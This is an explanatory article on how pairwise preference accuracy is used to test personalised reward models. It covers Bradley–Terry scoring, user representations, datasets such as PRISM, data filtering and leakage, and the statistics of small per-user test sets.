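# Pairwise preference accuracy as a test of whether a model has learned a user's preferences

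## How a model is tested on a user's choices between two responses

Preference-modelling accuracy, which many papers call pairwise accuracy or ranking accuracy, is the usual measure of whether a model has learned what one person likes. The tester takes pairs of responses from which that person has already chosen, hides the choices, and counts how often the model picks the same response. The measure is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a language model's responses two at a time and developers use the comparisons to train the model to give responses people prefer. Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, but researchers working on personalisation record who made each one because two people can want opposite responses to the same prompt.

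### From one choice to a dataset

A participant in PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models, asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this exchange as its running example.

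Such a record, a pairwise judgement, has four parts: the user u, the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. A dataset of N judgements is then

D = {(u₁, x₁, y₁⁺, y₁⁻), …, (u_N, x_N, y_N⁺, y_N⁻)}

None of the four parts gives the reason for the choice. The participant may have cared about the right name, the caveat or the full sentence. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call the problem of working out the reason "preference attribution". A tester also learns little about this participant from the South African example, because almost anyone would choose the right president over the wrong one. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give a more useful case for personalisation, in which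 one group of users wants detailed answers and another wants concise ones, so the same two responses appear in the data ranked in both orders.

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) set some users aside to stand in for new users. They train the shared part of the model on everyone else. For each user they set aside, they fit the personal part on some of that user's judgements (the adaptation pairs) and test the model on the rest (the test pairs). The adaptation set is small in practice, often 5 to 15 pairs according to Ryan and colleagues.

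### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single score. Nobody has true scores to train it on, only choices, so they need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this literature uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

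P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the user chooses either one is 50%. If one scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability that the user chooses it is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. A person with a mild preference will sometimes choose the other response, and these probabilities allow for that.

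Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 for a pair in which it scores 1 point lower.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and the amount added can differ for each prompt and user. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 1, that is no evidence that the user would like the poem more. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that testing on held-out pairs cannot expose this ambiguity, because the two responses in a test pair always share a prompt. The ambiguity does harm when someone later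 uses the score of a single response as an absolute measure of how much the user would like it.

A global reward model, trained on everyone's judgements together, gives all users the same scores. If half of them want detail and half want brevity, the best it can do is score the two kinds of answer equally. The personalised version adds a term for the user:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y₁; z_u) − r(x, y₂; z_u))

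Here z_u is whatever information the model has about user u. The form of the loss stays the same, and published methods differ mainly in what they use as z_u.

### Ways of representing a user

The most direct option is to train a separate reward model for each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits one Bradley–Terry model per user to form a "bank". But a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 2025), and few users will ever supply that many.

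Shenfeld and colleagues instead assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same ingredients. Their method, PReF, learns a small set of base reward functions from all users and describes each person by a list of weights:

r(x, y; z_u) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

For a new user, only the weights need to be estimated, which takes 10 to 20 answers. If one base function tracked length, a user who likes long responses would have a positive weight on it and a user who likes short ones a negative weight. LoRe, a closely related method, does not allow the negative weight because it requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to sum to one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this restriction on synthetic users with opposing tastes. With one base function, LoRe was at chance, 50.9%,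 while the paper's own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89.0%. With a second base function, LoRe reached 88.8%. PAL, another method in this family, represents each user as a weighted average of a few prototype users and scores a response by how well it matches that average.

Poddar and colleagues' method, VPL, uses a learned user embedding, a vector with no preset meaning. An encoder network takes a few of the user's judgements and outputs a probability distribution over this vector, and the reward model then receives the vector along with the text. For a new user, the encoder processes their judgements without further training. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach but gives the vector more weight when the evidence about the user is strong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context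 Is Not Enough*, argue that compressing a person's tastes into one vector can lose detail, and that a language model trained on text may make poor use of such a vector.

Another method describes the user's preferences in words instead of a vector. Ryan and colleagues prompt a language model to guess why the user made each past choice, discard the guesses that led to wrong predictions, and have the model write a short persona from the rest. They then put the persona and a few informative past choices into the prompt. People can read the persona, and the method works with models that outsiders can use only through a paid interface. A simpler and very common variant puts only the past choices in the prompt.

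### The accuracy formula

For a user u with a set T_u of test pairs,

accuracy(u) = (number of pairs in T_u with r(x, y⁺; z_u) > r(x, y⁻; z_u)) / (number of pairs in T_u)

Suppose a personalised reward model gives these scores on five test pairs from one user:

| Pair | Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
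| 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 75% | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 60% | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 35% | no |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 52% | yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | −1.8 | 92% | yes |

The model ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Guessing would give 50% on average. Pair 4, where the model's two scores were nearly equal, counts as much as pair 5, where they were far apart. The rejected response in pair 4 scored far higher than the chosen response in pair 5, but this doesn't affect the accuracy because the two responses belong to different prompts.

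Published accuracy figures cover many users. Some researchers pool all users' pairs and calculate one accuracy, while others calculate each user's accuracy and average the results. The two methods can give different figures when a few users supplied most of the data.

### Three kinds of model, three kinds of accuracy

The formula above applies to a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. Researchers also report an "accuracy" for two other kinds of model, and comparing accuracies across the three kinds can be misleading.

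A generative judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. The judge in Ryan and colleagues' experiments receives both responses at once and names the one the user would prefer. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a judge of the same name that writes a persona and a weighted list of criteria, then marks each response. They count a pair as correct only if the response the user chose has the higher mark, so a tie is an error. A judge that only names winners produces no scores for later steps to use, so *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) runs a knockout tournament to pick the best of 64 candidates with one.

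Ryan and colleagues tested judges and scalar reward models on the same pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. A judge built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.7% with no information about the user. Adding a persona and selected past choices raised its accuracy to 61.6%. A scalar reward model built on the same language model and fine-tuned on other judgements from the site scored 68.3%, also without information about the user. Its lead reflects training on thousands of examples of what the site's visitors tend to like. The judge gained its eight points from information about the individual user. Ryan and colleagues had also dropped every pair that five other judges all got right, which probably widened the gap between the judge and the scalar model.

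The remaining kind of accuracy comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses, on the pairs themselves. DPO has no separate reward model. In its place the Bradley–Terry loss contains an implied reward,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before, and β is a constant. Accuracy here can mean that the chosen response has the higher implied reward, or simply that the policy gives it the higher probability. The two can disagree. Plain probability falls with every added word, so it favours short responses unless the tester corrects for length.

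Rezk and colleagues argue that DPO accuracies and reward-model accuracies are not comparable. A reward model is an intermediate product used to steer another model, while DPO accuracy describes the policy itself, though only the probabilities it gives to existing text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the reward implied by a DPO policy consistently ranked new pairs less well than an explicitly trained reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the implied reward's heavier reliance on surface features of the wording, even when both models share the same data, loss and starting point. A low DPO accuracy may therefore have little to do with how well the policy writes for the user.

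### From a preference model to a response

Developers can use knowledge of a user's choices to generate new text in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N candidate responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This needs no further training, but every answer requires N generations.

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the response is being generated. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a weighted reward score to the log-probability of each, and keeps the token with the highest total.

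Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the original. Rezk and colleagues consider a separate training run for each user computationally infeasible. Poddar and colleagues train a single policy that takes z as an input.

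Direct preference training, of which DPO is the standard example, trains the policy on the pairs in one stage. With in-context learning, the developer puts examples of the user's choices or writing in the prompt and does no training for the individual user.

### The assumption behind the test

The accuracy formula does not depend on any of these routes. It covers responses that already exist, usually from other models, while a user of a personalised assistant will receive text that nobody has yet judged. Reporting accuracy as evidence of personalisation assumes that a model that predicts a person's choices better will also lead to better responses for that person. Rezk and colleagues find this assumption implicit in most of the field.

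Researchers rely on pairwise accuracy largely because it is convenient. Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but describe it as expensive and hard to scale. Personalisation makes it harder still, because the right judge of a new response is the person whose choices went into the model. Shenfeld and colleagues did go back to real users, who preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Testing a variant of the method in the same way would require people to judge a new batch of text.

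Measuring accuracy requires no new judgements from people. Scoring the existing ones takes minutes or hours of computing, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same pairs, which can reveal mistakes. When Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe, they got lower accuracies than the published ones, and correspondence with LoRe's developers pointed to a bug in the code that prepared the data.

Researchers have begun to test whether the assumption holds. Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy, which applies the same count to the score used during generation, and compared newly generated text with what users had written themselves. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' accuracies with the quality of the responses they produce under Best-of-N sampling and PPO.

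## Choosing the judgements and splitting them into training and test sets

The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on whose choices go into the test pairs and which other choices the model may learn from. Published papers differ on both, sometimes while using the same dataset name.

### PRISM and other records of people's choices

Much of this research uses the PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. They then started a conversation with a prompt of their own. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation, giving two responses at each later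 turn for the participant to rate.

A tester has to turn these ratings into pairs, and papers that report accuracy "on PRISM" can use quite different sets of pairs. Four rated responses give six possible pairs, and two give one. Ryan and colleagues use every possible pair. Rezk and colleagues use about 27,000 training judgements, or 22 for each of 1,232 people. *LoRe* (2025) leaves out participants with fewer than six dialogues and has fewer than four examples per person on average.

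The turn a pair comes from also matters. First-turn responses come from different models, and one may be plainly better, as in the exchange about South Africa's president that Liu and colleagues use. Later responses come from a single model and probably differ less. Knowing which models people generally like therefore improves accuracy more on a test set made mostly of first-turn pairs.

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) compared five public preference datasets and found that only PRISM has lasting user identifiers, survey answers, numerical ratings and several responses to the same prompt. They list Chatbot Arena as anonymous, but Ryan and colleagues could use it because their release of 33,000 conversations links each conversation to one of 13,383 visitors. It is therefore worth checking the particular release and not just the dataset's name.

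TL;DR, a dataset of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, has few annotators and many judgements from each. Rezk and colleagues train on 10 annotators with about 2,100 judgements each and adapt to 31 others with 100 each. They describe the preferences in the dataset as binary and stylistic. *LoRe* uses 50 examples from each new TL;DR user but fewer than four from each new PRISM user. High accuracy on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for users who have supplied only a few judgements.

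### What filtering does to the score

Many recorded choices reveal little about individual taste, so Ryan and colleagues applied three filters to PRISM and Chatbot Arena to create PersonalRewardBench, which is different from the later Personalized RewardBench. The PRISM part has 723 users with a median of 22 pairs each, and the Chatbot Arena part has 131 users with a median of 7. The 22 pairs in PRISM typically come from only five conversations, and several may concern the same topic, so they carry less information about a person than 22 unrelated choices would.

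The first filter keeps users with at least five pairs, since each user needs some pairs for adaptation and some for testing. It removes more than 10,000 Chatbot Arena visitors but keeps most of PRISM. The Chatbot Arena score therefore covers only people who used the site repeatedly. Ryan and colleagues point out that many visitors go there to try the models, so even these users' prompts may not resemble what people ask an assistant at work or at home.

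In the second filter, GPT-4o-mini decides whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response is better. The instructions exclude prompts with a single correct answer, such as the question about South Africa's president, as well as translations, trick questions and pairs in which one response is nonsense. Ryan and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand to develop the filter, which reached 83% accuracy against those labels. The filtered set is closer to a test of personalisation, but it includes only pairs that a language model classes, sometimes wrongly, as matters of taste. The score therefore no longer describes performance on a user's ordinary mix of questions.

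The third filter is meant to remove pairs with an obvious winner. Five language models judge every remaining pair in both orders, and Ryan and colleagues drop a pair if all five get it right. This filter changes the score most, because it uses the user's actual choice to decide whether the pair stays. Suppose a new judge is right on 65% of the unfiltered pairs, including the 30% that all five models get right. After filtering, it is right on 35 of every 70 remaining pairs, or 50%, which is the score expected from guessing.

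The selection lowers scores most for judges that resemble the five models used to make it. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five, scored 56.7% on the Chatbot Arena subset and 54.4% on the PRISM subset when it had no information about the user. These scores are low partly because of the selection. The subsets are still useful for comparing methods with each other, because removing the easy pairs that any competent judge would get right makes the effect of knowing the user easier to see. However, scores on the subsets are not comparable with scores on unfiltered PRISM.

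### Ties and small rating gaps

If a participant gives two responses the same rating, there is no choice to predict and the tester has to drop the pair. Near-ties are harder to deal with, because someone who rates one response 71 and another 70 might well reverse the order the next day. Ryan and colleagues drop PRISM pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, who study which response a system should show rather than pairwise accuracy, filter much more strictly. They keep only turns with four responses and a rating spread of more than 30 points, which leaves 5,011 of 27,151 turns (18.5%). They report that their results also hold with cut-offs of 10 and 20 points.

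A stricter cut-off for excluding close pairs usually raises accuracy without any change in the model. For example, if a model is right on 52% of the close pairs and 68% of the others, and close pairs make up 40% of the data, its accuracy is 61.6% with the close pairs and 68% without them.

A fixed cut-off also affects some people more than others, because participants use the scale differently. Their average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. A 10-point rule will remove most of the pairs from someone who keeps every rating between 60 and 75, but few from someone who uses the whole scale. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping all pairs except exact ties and reporting accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps.

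### Choices made by models

Synthetic datasets avoid the shortage of judgements per person. Perspective, released with the personalisation method Drift, has about 7,645 pairs for each persona. That is more than 300 times the median per person in Ryan and colleagues' PRISM subset, and enough to train a separate reward model for every persona.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller set, Attributes, from seven traits, each with two directions, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. Each of its 84 users is a language model instructed to prefer two of these directions, for example verbose and formal. All 84 judge the same 100 pairs. The experimenter knows every user's true preferences and can therefore check whether a method recovers them. However, these users differ only in ways the designers thought of.

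PersonalLLM simulates users by mixing existing reward models in different proportions, rather than by role-play. LoRe assumes that real people's preferences have this same form, and it reports beating the other methods in every PersonalLLM setting. Because the dataset is built on LoRe's own assumption, the result shows that the method can find this structure where it exists, but not whether real people's preferences have it.

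Synthetic judgements can also appear under the name of a human dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the "PRISM" experiments for their method, PReF, use PRISM's prompts and survey answers but none of the participants' own ratings. They selected 2,262 controversial prompts and took one response to each from PRISM. They then picked a participant at random and had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrite the response to suit that person's survey profile. For each pair of original and rewritten responses, they sampled 50 profiles and asked a language model which response a person with that profile would prefer.

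Rezk and colleagues examined the code and data that Shenfeld and colleagues released, and counted 90,450 training judgements on 1,809 pairs, with exactly 50 simulated users for every pair. Shenfeld and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge in their paper, but their code calls the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. They report about 110,000 judgements in total, which fits Rezk and colleagues' count if that count covers only the 80% used for training.

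A model that scores well on this data has learned how GPT-4o-mini role-plays a survey profile. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested how closely such role-play matches the real person by having GPT-4o play each participant in an experiment they had also taken part in. The simulations reproduced the broad ranking of the models, but they matched participants' individual judgements much less often than people agree with themselves. They also showed stronger position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. The simulated participants were much more alike than the real ones, which is a serious problem here because a personalisation test depends on users being different.

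The sources also differ in how many users judge the same pair:

| Dataset | Who chooses | Users | Judgements per user | Users judging each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues' training set | the participant | 1,232 | 22 on average | almost always one |
| PRISM, Ryan and colleagues' subset | the participant | 723 | median 22 | almost always one |
| Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues' subset | the site visitor | 131 | median 7 | almost always one |
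| PReF's relabelled PRISM, training part | GPT-4o-mini | 1,200 profiles | 75 on average | 50 |
| Attributes | GPT-4o | 84 personas | 100 | 84 |

### Why shared prompts matter

Shenfeld and colleagues relabelled PRISM because their method needs multiple users to judge the same pairs of responses. The method starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair, and looks for a few patterns that explain the rows. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so in the original data almost every column has only one entry, and the table can't show how one person's choice on a pair relates to another's.

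The lack of overlap is a problem for every other method too, because it mixes up differences between users with differences between their topics. Suppose Ana asks for recipes and always picks the shorter answer, while Ben asks about politics and always picks the longer one. Ana may like brevity, or short answers may suit recipes. We could tell which only from Ben's choices about recipes or Ana's about politics, and the dataset doesn't include either.

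The point holds for any personalised reward model. If only one user ever asked each prompt x, call that user u(x), and define a global reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y; z_u(x))

R gives everyone the same scores, yet it makes the same prediction as the personalised model on every pair in the dataset, so we cannot tell from the choices alone which of the two is right. A real global model would have to infer who the user is from the prompt. It could do this only partly, but the topic and phrasing give plenty of clues.

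A personalised model can gain accuracy by learning which kind of answer suits the user's usual topics, and a tester may mistake this for knowledge of the person. A global model can also learn part of the user's taste through those topics, which makes personalisation seem to add less than it does.

Having different users judge the same pairs removes the ambiguity. If Ana and Ben judge the same two responses and choose differently, a model that scores the responses the same way for both users must be wrong about one of them. Predicting both choices correctly requires some information about who is choosing. PReF's relabelled data makes this comparison possible, but only between simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues say that an important goal for future work is a large dataset in which real people judge the same pairs.

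### Splitting by pair, conversation and user

With PRISM, all pairs from one turn should go on the same side of the split. Shuffling all the pairs and holding some back is simpler, but the adaptation pairs can then reveal the answers to test pairs. Suppose a participant rates four responses A, B, C and D at 90, 70, 40 and 20. If the adaptation pairs show that A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, the other three results follow by logic, and a model can get them right without learning anything about the participant's tastes.

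Later turns can also reveal which response the user chose. The prompt for a second turn includes the conversation so far, and PRISM continues each conversation with the top-rated model. If a tester holds back a first-turn pair in which the user preferred A to B, but uses the second turn for adaptation, the second-turn prompt contains the full text of A but not B. The model can then pick the winner just by recognising A. Removing the history helps, but both second-turn responses still come from the model that wrote A and may share its style. The safe rule is to keep each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The risk is widespread, since nearly 92% of Ryan and colleagues' PRISM subset is multi-turn.

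Ryan and colleagues order each user's conversations by time, then use the first 50% of the data for adaptation, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for testing. This keeps anything that happened after a test choice out of the adaptation data. It also matches how people would use a personalised assistant, which can learn only from their past conversations. However, each user's test set is very small. A typical Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, about two of which are left for testing.

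Splitting by conversation shows how well a model predicts new choices by people it already knows. A test on new users also needs people set aside from the shared training, as in Rezk and colleagues' experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues divide the prompts as well as the users, which gives four sets:

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Users in training | training set | validation set |
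| New users | calibration set (adaptation pairs) | test set |

The calibration set requires judgements by new users on old prompts. Real PRISM has almost no such judgements, so its adaptation pairs for new users also use new prompts.

Accuracy is worth reporting separately for known and new users, because a single pooled figure can hide a difference between them. *LoRe* splits PRISM into 643 known and 643 new users, and reports that VPL, which encodes a user's judgements as a vector, does well on known users and significantly worse on new ones.

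Baselines need the same care. Ryan and colleagues' fine-tuned global reward model trains on everything except the test users' test pairs. This includes those users' other judgements and the pairs that the filters removed. The model never sees a test pair, so there is no leakage, but it has trained on other judgements from the test users. A fair write-up lists which judgements each model had access to. It also identifies the users on whom the researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate, since tuning on the test users inflates the model's score. Ryan and colleagues tune on separate users, 65 in PRISM and 19 in Chatbot Arena.

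However the judgements are split, the test set won't be new to a language model that was trained on the dataset before the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no information about the user, scored 68.1% on the Chatbot Arena subset but 56.5% on the PRISM subset. Ryan and colleagues think it is plausible that Google tuned its recent models on the public Chatbot Arena data.

### The fault in LoRe's released code

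Like Eldagla and colleagues, Rezk and colleagues had trouble with LoRe's code. They say that the released version does not reproduce the paper's PRISM results, and they attribute this to "issues in dataset preparation". They cite a report on the code's public issue tracker but do not say which step went wrong, so the fault could be leakage between the training and test sets, wrongly assigned choices or something else.

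The size of the error is also uncertain. When Rezk and colleagues prepared the PRISM data themselves, two versions of LoRe scored 56.5% and 60.3% on all test pairs from new users. But they trained a much smaller model from scratch, while one of the original versions started from a strong existing reward model. The gap between their figures and the published ones therefore reflects other changes as well as the error.

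LoRe's original PRISM accuracies and its comparison of other methods on that data are not a sound baseline until someone publishes corrected figures. Readers of later papers should check whether the LoRe figures come from a new run or from the original tables. Testers can quickly check their own data by searching the training file, including the conversation histories, for the text of every test response. This finds duplicated pairs as well as leaks like the one from later PRISM turns.

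### Pairs built from an author's own writing

Some datasets contain no choices. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to recognise a person's writing style from a single sample. Their texts come from a collection of news articles by 50 authors and a collection of emails, essays, blogs and other writing by 21 authors. The "chosen" text in a pair is either another piece by the same author or a copy of a sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The "rejected" text is either by a different author or by a language model that wrote loosely on the topic or imitated the author's style.

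No author appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The main test set has 334 pairs from five authors. The 7-billion-parameter PersRM-R1 scored 93.8% on the news articles and 94.6% on the mixed writing. It scored 92.3% on another 439 pairs from kinds of writing it was not trained on, such as interviews and chat logs.

These figures are far above any in Ryan and colleagues' experiments, and most of the difference comes from the pairs. Telling one author from another, or from an off-topic text, is much easier than predicting which of two reasonable answers someone will prefer. Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.3% on both parts of Li and colleagues' main test set without any special training. Ryan and colleagues gave the slightly newer Llama 3.3 70B examples of each user's past choices, and its best results were 62.0% on the Chatbot Arena subset and 57.8% on the PRISM subset.

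The two tests also measure different things. How a person writes is imperfect evidence of what they want to read, since someone who sends two-line emails may still want long explanations from an assistant. The accuracy Li and colleagues report shows that a model can recognise a style. It would be evidence of learned preferences only if the user wants text that sounds like their own, as they might when an assistant drafts their emails.

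The choice of rejected texts can also invalidate such a test, though less obviously. Rezk and colleagues built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, in which the chosen response is the title that a researcher gave to their own paper. They first used a language model to write the rejected titles, but found that a very simple classifier could tell them from the real ones by traces of machine writing. A reward model could therefore have scored well without learning anything about the researcher. They switched to real titles from papers with similar abstracts. Even then, a global reward model with no information about the author picked the right title 85.0% of the time, probably because a paper's own title fits its abstract better than a borrowed one.

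## Sampling error and the limit set by inconsistent judgements

A reward model that ranks 13 of a user's 20 test pairs correctly has an accuracy of 65%, but it could easily have got 11 or 15 right on another 20 pairs from the same person. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true accuracy in about 95% of such tests. For n independent pairs and a measured accuracy a, it is roughly

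a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With a = 0.65 and n = 20, the interval is 65% ± 21 points, or 44% to 86%. It includes 50%, so the result does not rule out guessing. The formula is crude for so few pairs, but the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, runs from 43% to 82% and also includes 50%.

An interval of ±5 points requires about 350 pairs, and one of ±2 points requires about 2,200. Few real users supply that many. A typical Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' data has two test pairs, so their measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Averaging over many users gives a usable figure for the group, but it doesn't show which of them the model works for.

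### Why to resample whole users

The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but PRISM's pairs are not. The six pairs from a turn with four rated responses all come from one ordering. Suppose the participant ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the model ranks them D, A, B, C. The model has misplaced only D, yet it gets three of the six pairs wrong. For a model that ranks at random, six pairs from one ordering carry about as much information as four independent pairs. Pairs from one person also share topics and habits of judgement, so a model that is wrong about someone's taste tends to get many of their pairs wrong together.

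Testers can allow for all of this by resampling users instead of pairs. They draw 139 users at random with replacement from a test set of 139, so some users appear more than once and others not at all. They include all of a user's pairs each time that user is drawn. They then calculate the accuracy, repeat the process a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

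Collecting more pairs per person does not remove the sampling error that comes from testing few people. On TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues test on only 31 new users. If a model's true accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 31 people has a 95% confidence interval of at least ±3.5 points, however many pairs each person judged.

To compare two models, the tester should use the same resampled users for both and calculate the difference between their scores. Suppose the models score 60% and 63% on the same 500 independent pairs. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a difference of 3 ± 6 points. But if the models disagree on only 25 pairs, and the second is right on 20 of them, comparing them pair by pair gives 3 ± 2 points.

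In many papers, the ± after each accuracy measures something other than sampling error. Where Rezk and colleagues define theirs, it is the standard deviation across random seeds. They train the same model several times from different random starting points and test every version on the same data. Their table for TL;DR gives an off-the-shelf language model a policy accuracy of 62.00 ± 0.00. They did not retrain that model, so its score did not vary, but a different group of annotators would still have produced a different score.

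### Pooled and per-user averages

Suppose one user has 200 test pairs and nine others have 20 each. The model gets 80% of the first user's pairs right and 60% for each of the others. Pooling all the pairs gives 268 correct out of 380, or 70.5%. Averaging the ten users' accuracies gives 62%.

The pooled figure estimates how often the model is right about a judgement picked at random from the dataset. Someone building a personalised assistant usually wants to know how often it is right for a person picked at random, which the per-user average estimates. However, this average gives a user with two pairs as much weight as a user with 200, which adds noise.

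Resampling whole users also shows how much the pooled figure depends on the one heavy user. About 35% of the draws leave that person out, which gives a pooled accuracy of 60%. Draws that include them once give 70.5%, and draws that include them twice give 74.3%. Readers can spot this kind of dependence if a paper reports both averages and the number of pairs per user.

### A published accuracy based on 139 pairs

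In their main text, Rezk and colleagues report that a global reward model reached 77.9% accuracy on PRISM. They had cut the test set to one pair for each of 139 new users because policy accuracy took a lot of computation. In an appendix, they report that the same model reached 64.5% on all the test pairs from new users.

Sampling error accounts for only part of the gap. If the true accuracy were 64.5%, 95% of samples of 139 independent pairs would give a result within about 8 points of it. The gap is 13.4 points, and chance would produce a gap that large in about one sample in a thousand. The variation between training runs makes the gap somewhat less surprising but does not fully explain it.

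The other eight methods in the comparison also scored lower on the full set, by 3 to 12 points. The 139 pairs were therefore probably easier than the rest, since easier pairs raise every model's score. We don't know why. If the researchers took the first pair on each user's list, for example, the sample would contain more opening turns, which tend to be easier to predict. Weighting may also matter, because the sample has one pair per user, while the full set gives more weight to users with many pairs. A copying error is also possible, because the same appendix lists 64.51% as the global model's policy accuracy at all four policy sizes, although this may be a coincidence.

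The global model still comes first in the full results, so Rezk and colleagues say that their conclusions are unchanged. But its lead over PReF, the runner-up, falls from 3.6 points to 1.8, and every method below the top three swaps places with a neighbour. The figure to cite from the paper for the global model's accuracy on PRISM is 64.5%.

### The consistency ceiling

Even an unlimited number of test pairs would not let a perfect model score 100%, because people contradict themselves. Suppose a user has a stable preference on every pair and each recorded judgement matches it with probability q, independently of the others. If the user judges a pair twice, the two judgements agree when both match the preference or both miss it. The probability of agreement is therefore

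A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If people repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time, A = 0.68 and q = 0.80. A model that correctly predicted every stable preference would agree with the recorded choices 80% of the time, and no model could have a higher expected accuracy. This ceiling is above 68% because a retest compares two judgements that may each be wrong, while an accuracy test compares the model's prediction with only one.

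The same reasoning converts a measured accuracy into an estimate of how often the model is right about the stable preference. If that share is t,

measured accuracy = tq + (1 − t)(1 − q)

With q = 0.80, a measured accuracy of 65% means that t is 75%. The noise also shrinks the differences between models, so a real advantage of 5 points is measured as 3. Extra test pairs narrow the interval but don't correct this shrinkage.

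The formula treats all pairs as equally hard to judge, but real pairs vary in difficulty. A person who always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and answers at random on the other 64% would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but the best possible model would score 68%, not 80%. These two cases are the extremes, so as long as the errors are independent, the ceiling lies between the retest agreement A and the value of q from the formula.

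Repeated judgements may also not be independent. Participants who remember their first answer and repeat it raise the agreement without judging more reliably. A habit of choosing the response on the left has the same effect if the order stays fixed, and a model that sees the order could learn the habit and score above q. Researchers can guard against both problems by waiting before they repeat a question and then reversing the order of the responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions and reports that its annotators were highly consistent, though they were judging how similar two responses were, not which one they preferred.

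A person's taste may also change between sessions, and the formula counts this change as error. Repeating the questions at several intervals can separate real change from random error, because random error lowers agreement equally at every interval, while real change lowers it more at longer ones. The survey in *HorizonBench* (2026) is suitable for this because 160 people rated the same 52 preference items seven times, two weeks apart. But those items are general preferences, so the survey can't give a ceiling for choices between two responses.

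### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, includes a small retest of people's choices between responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. A model had written one answer with access to memories about the participant and the other without. Participants rated each pair on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

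| First judgement | Same response preferred after three days | Agreement (A) | Value of q from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
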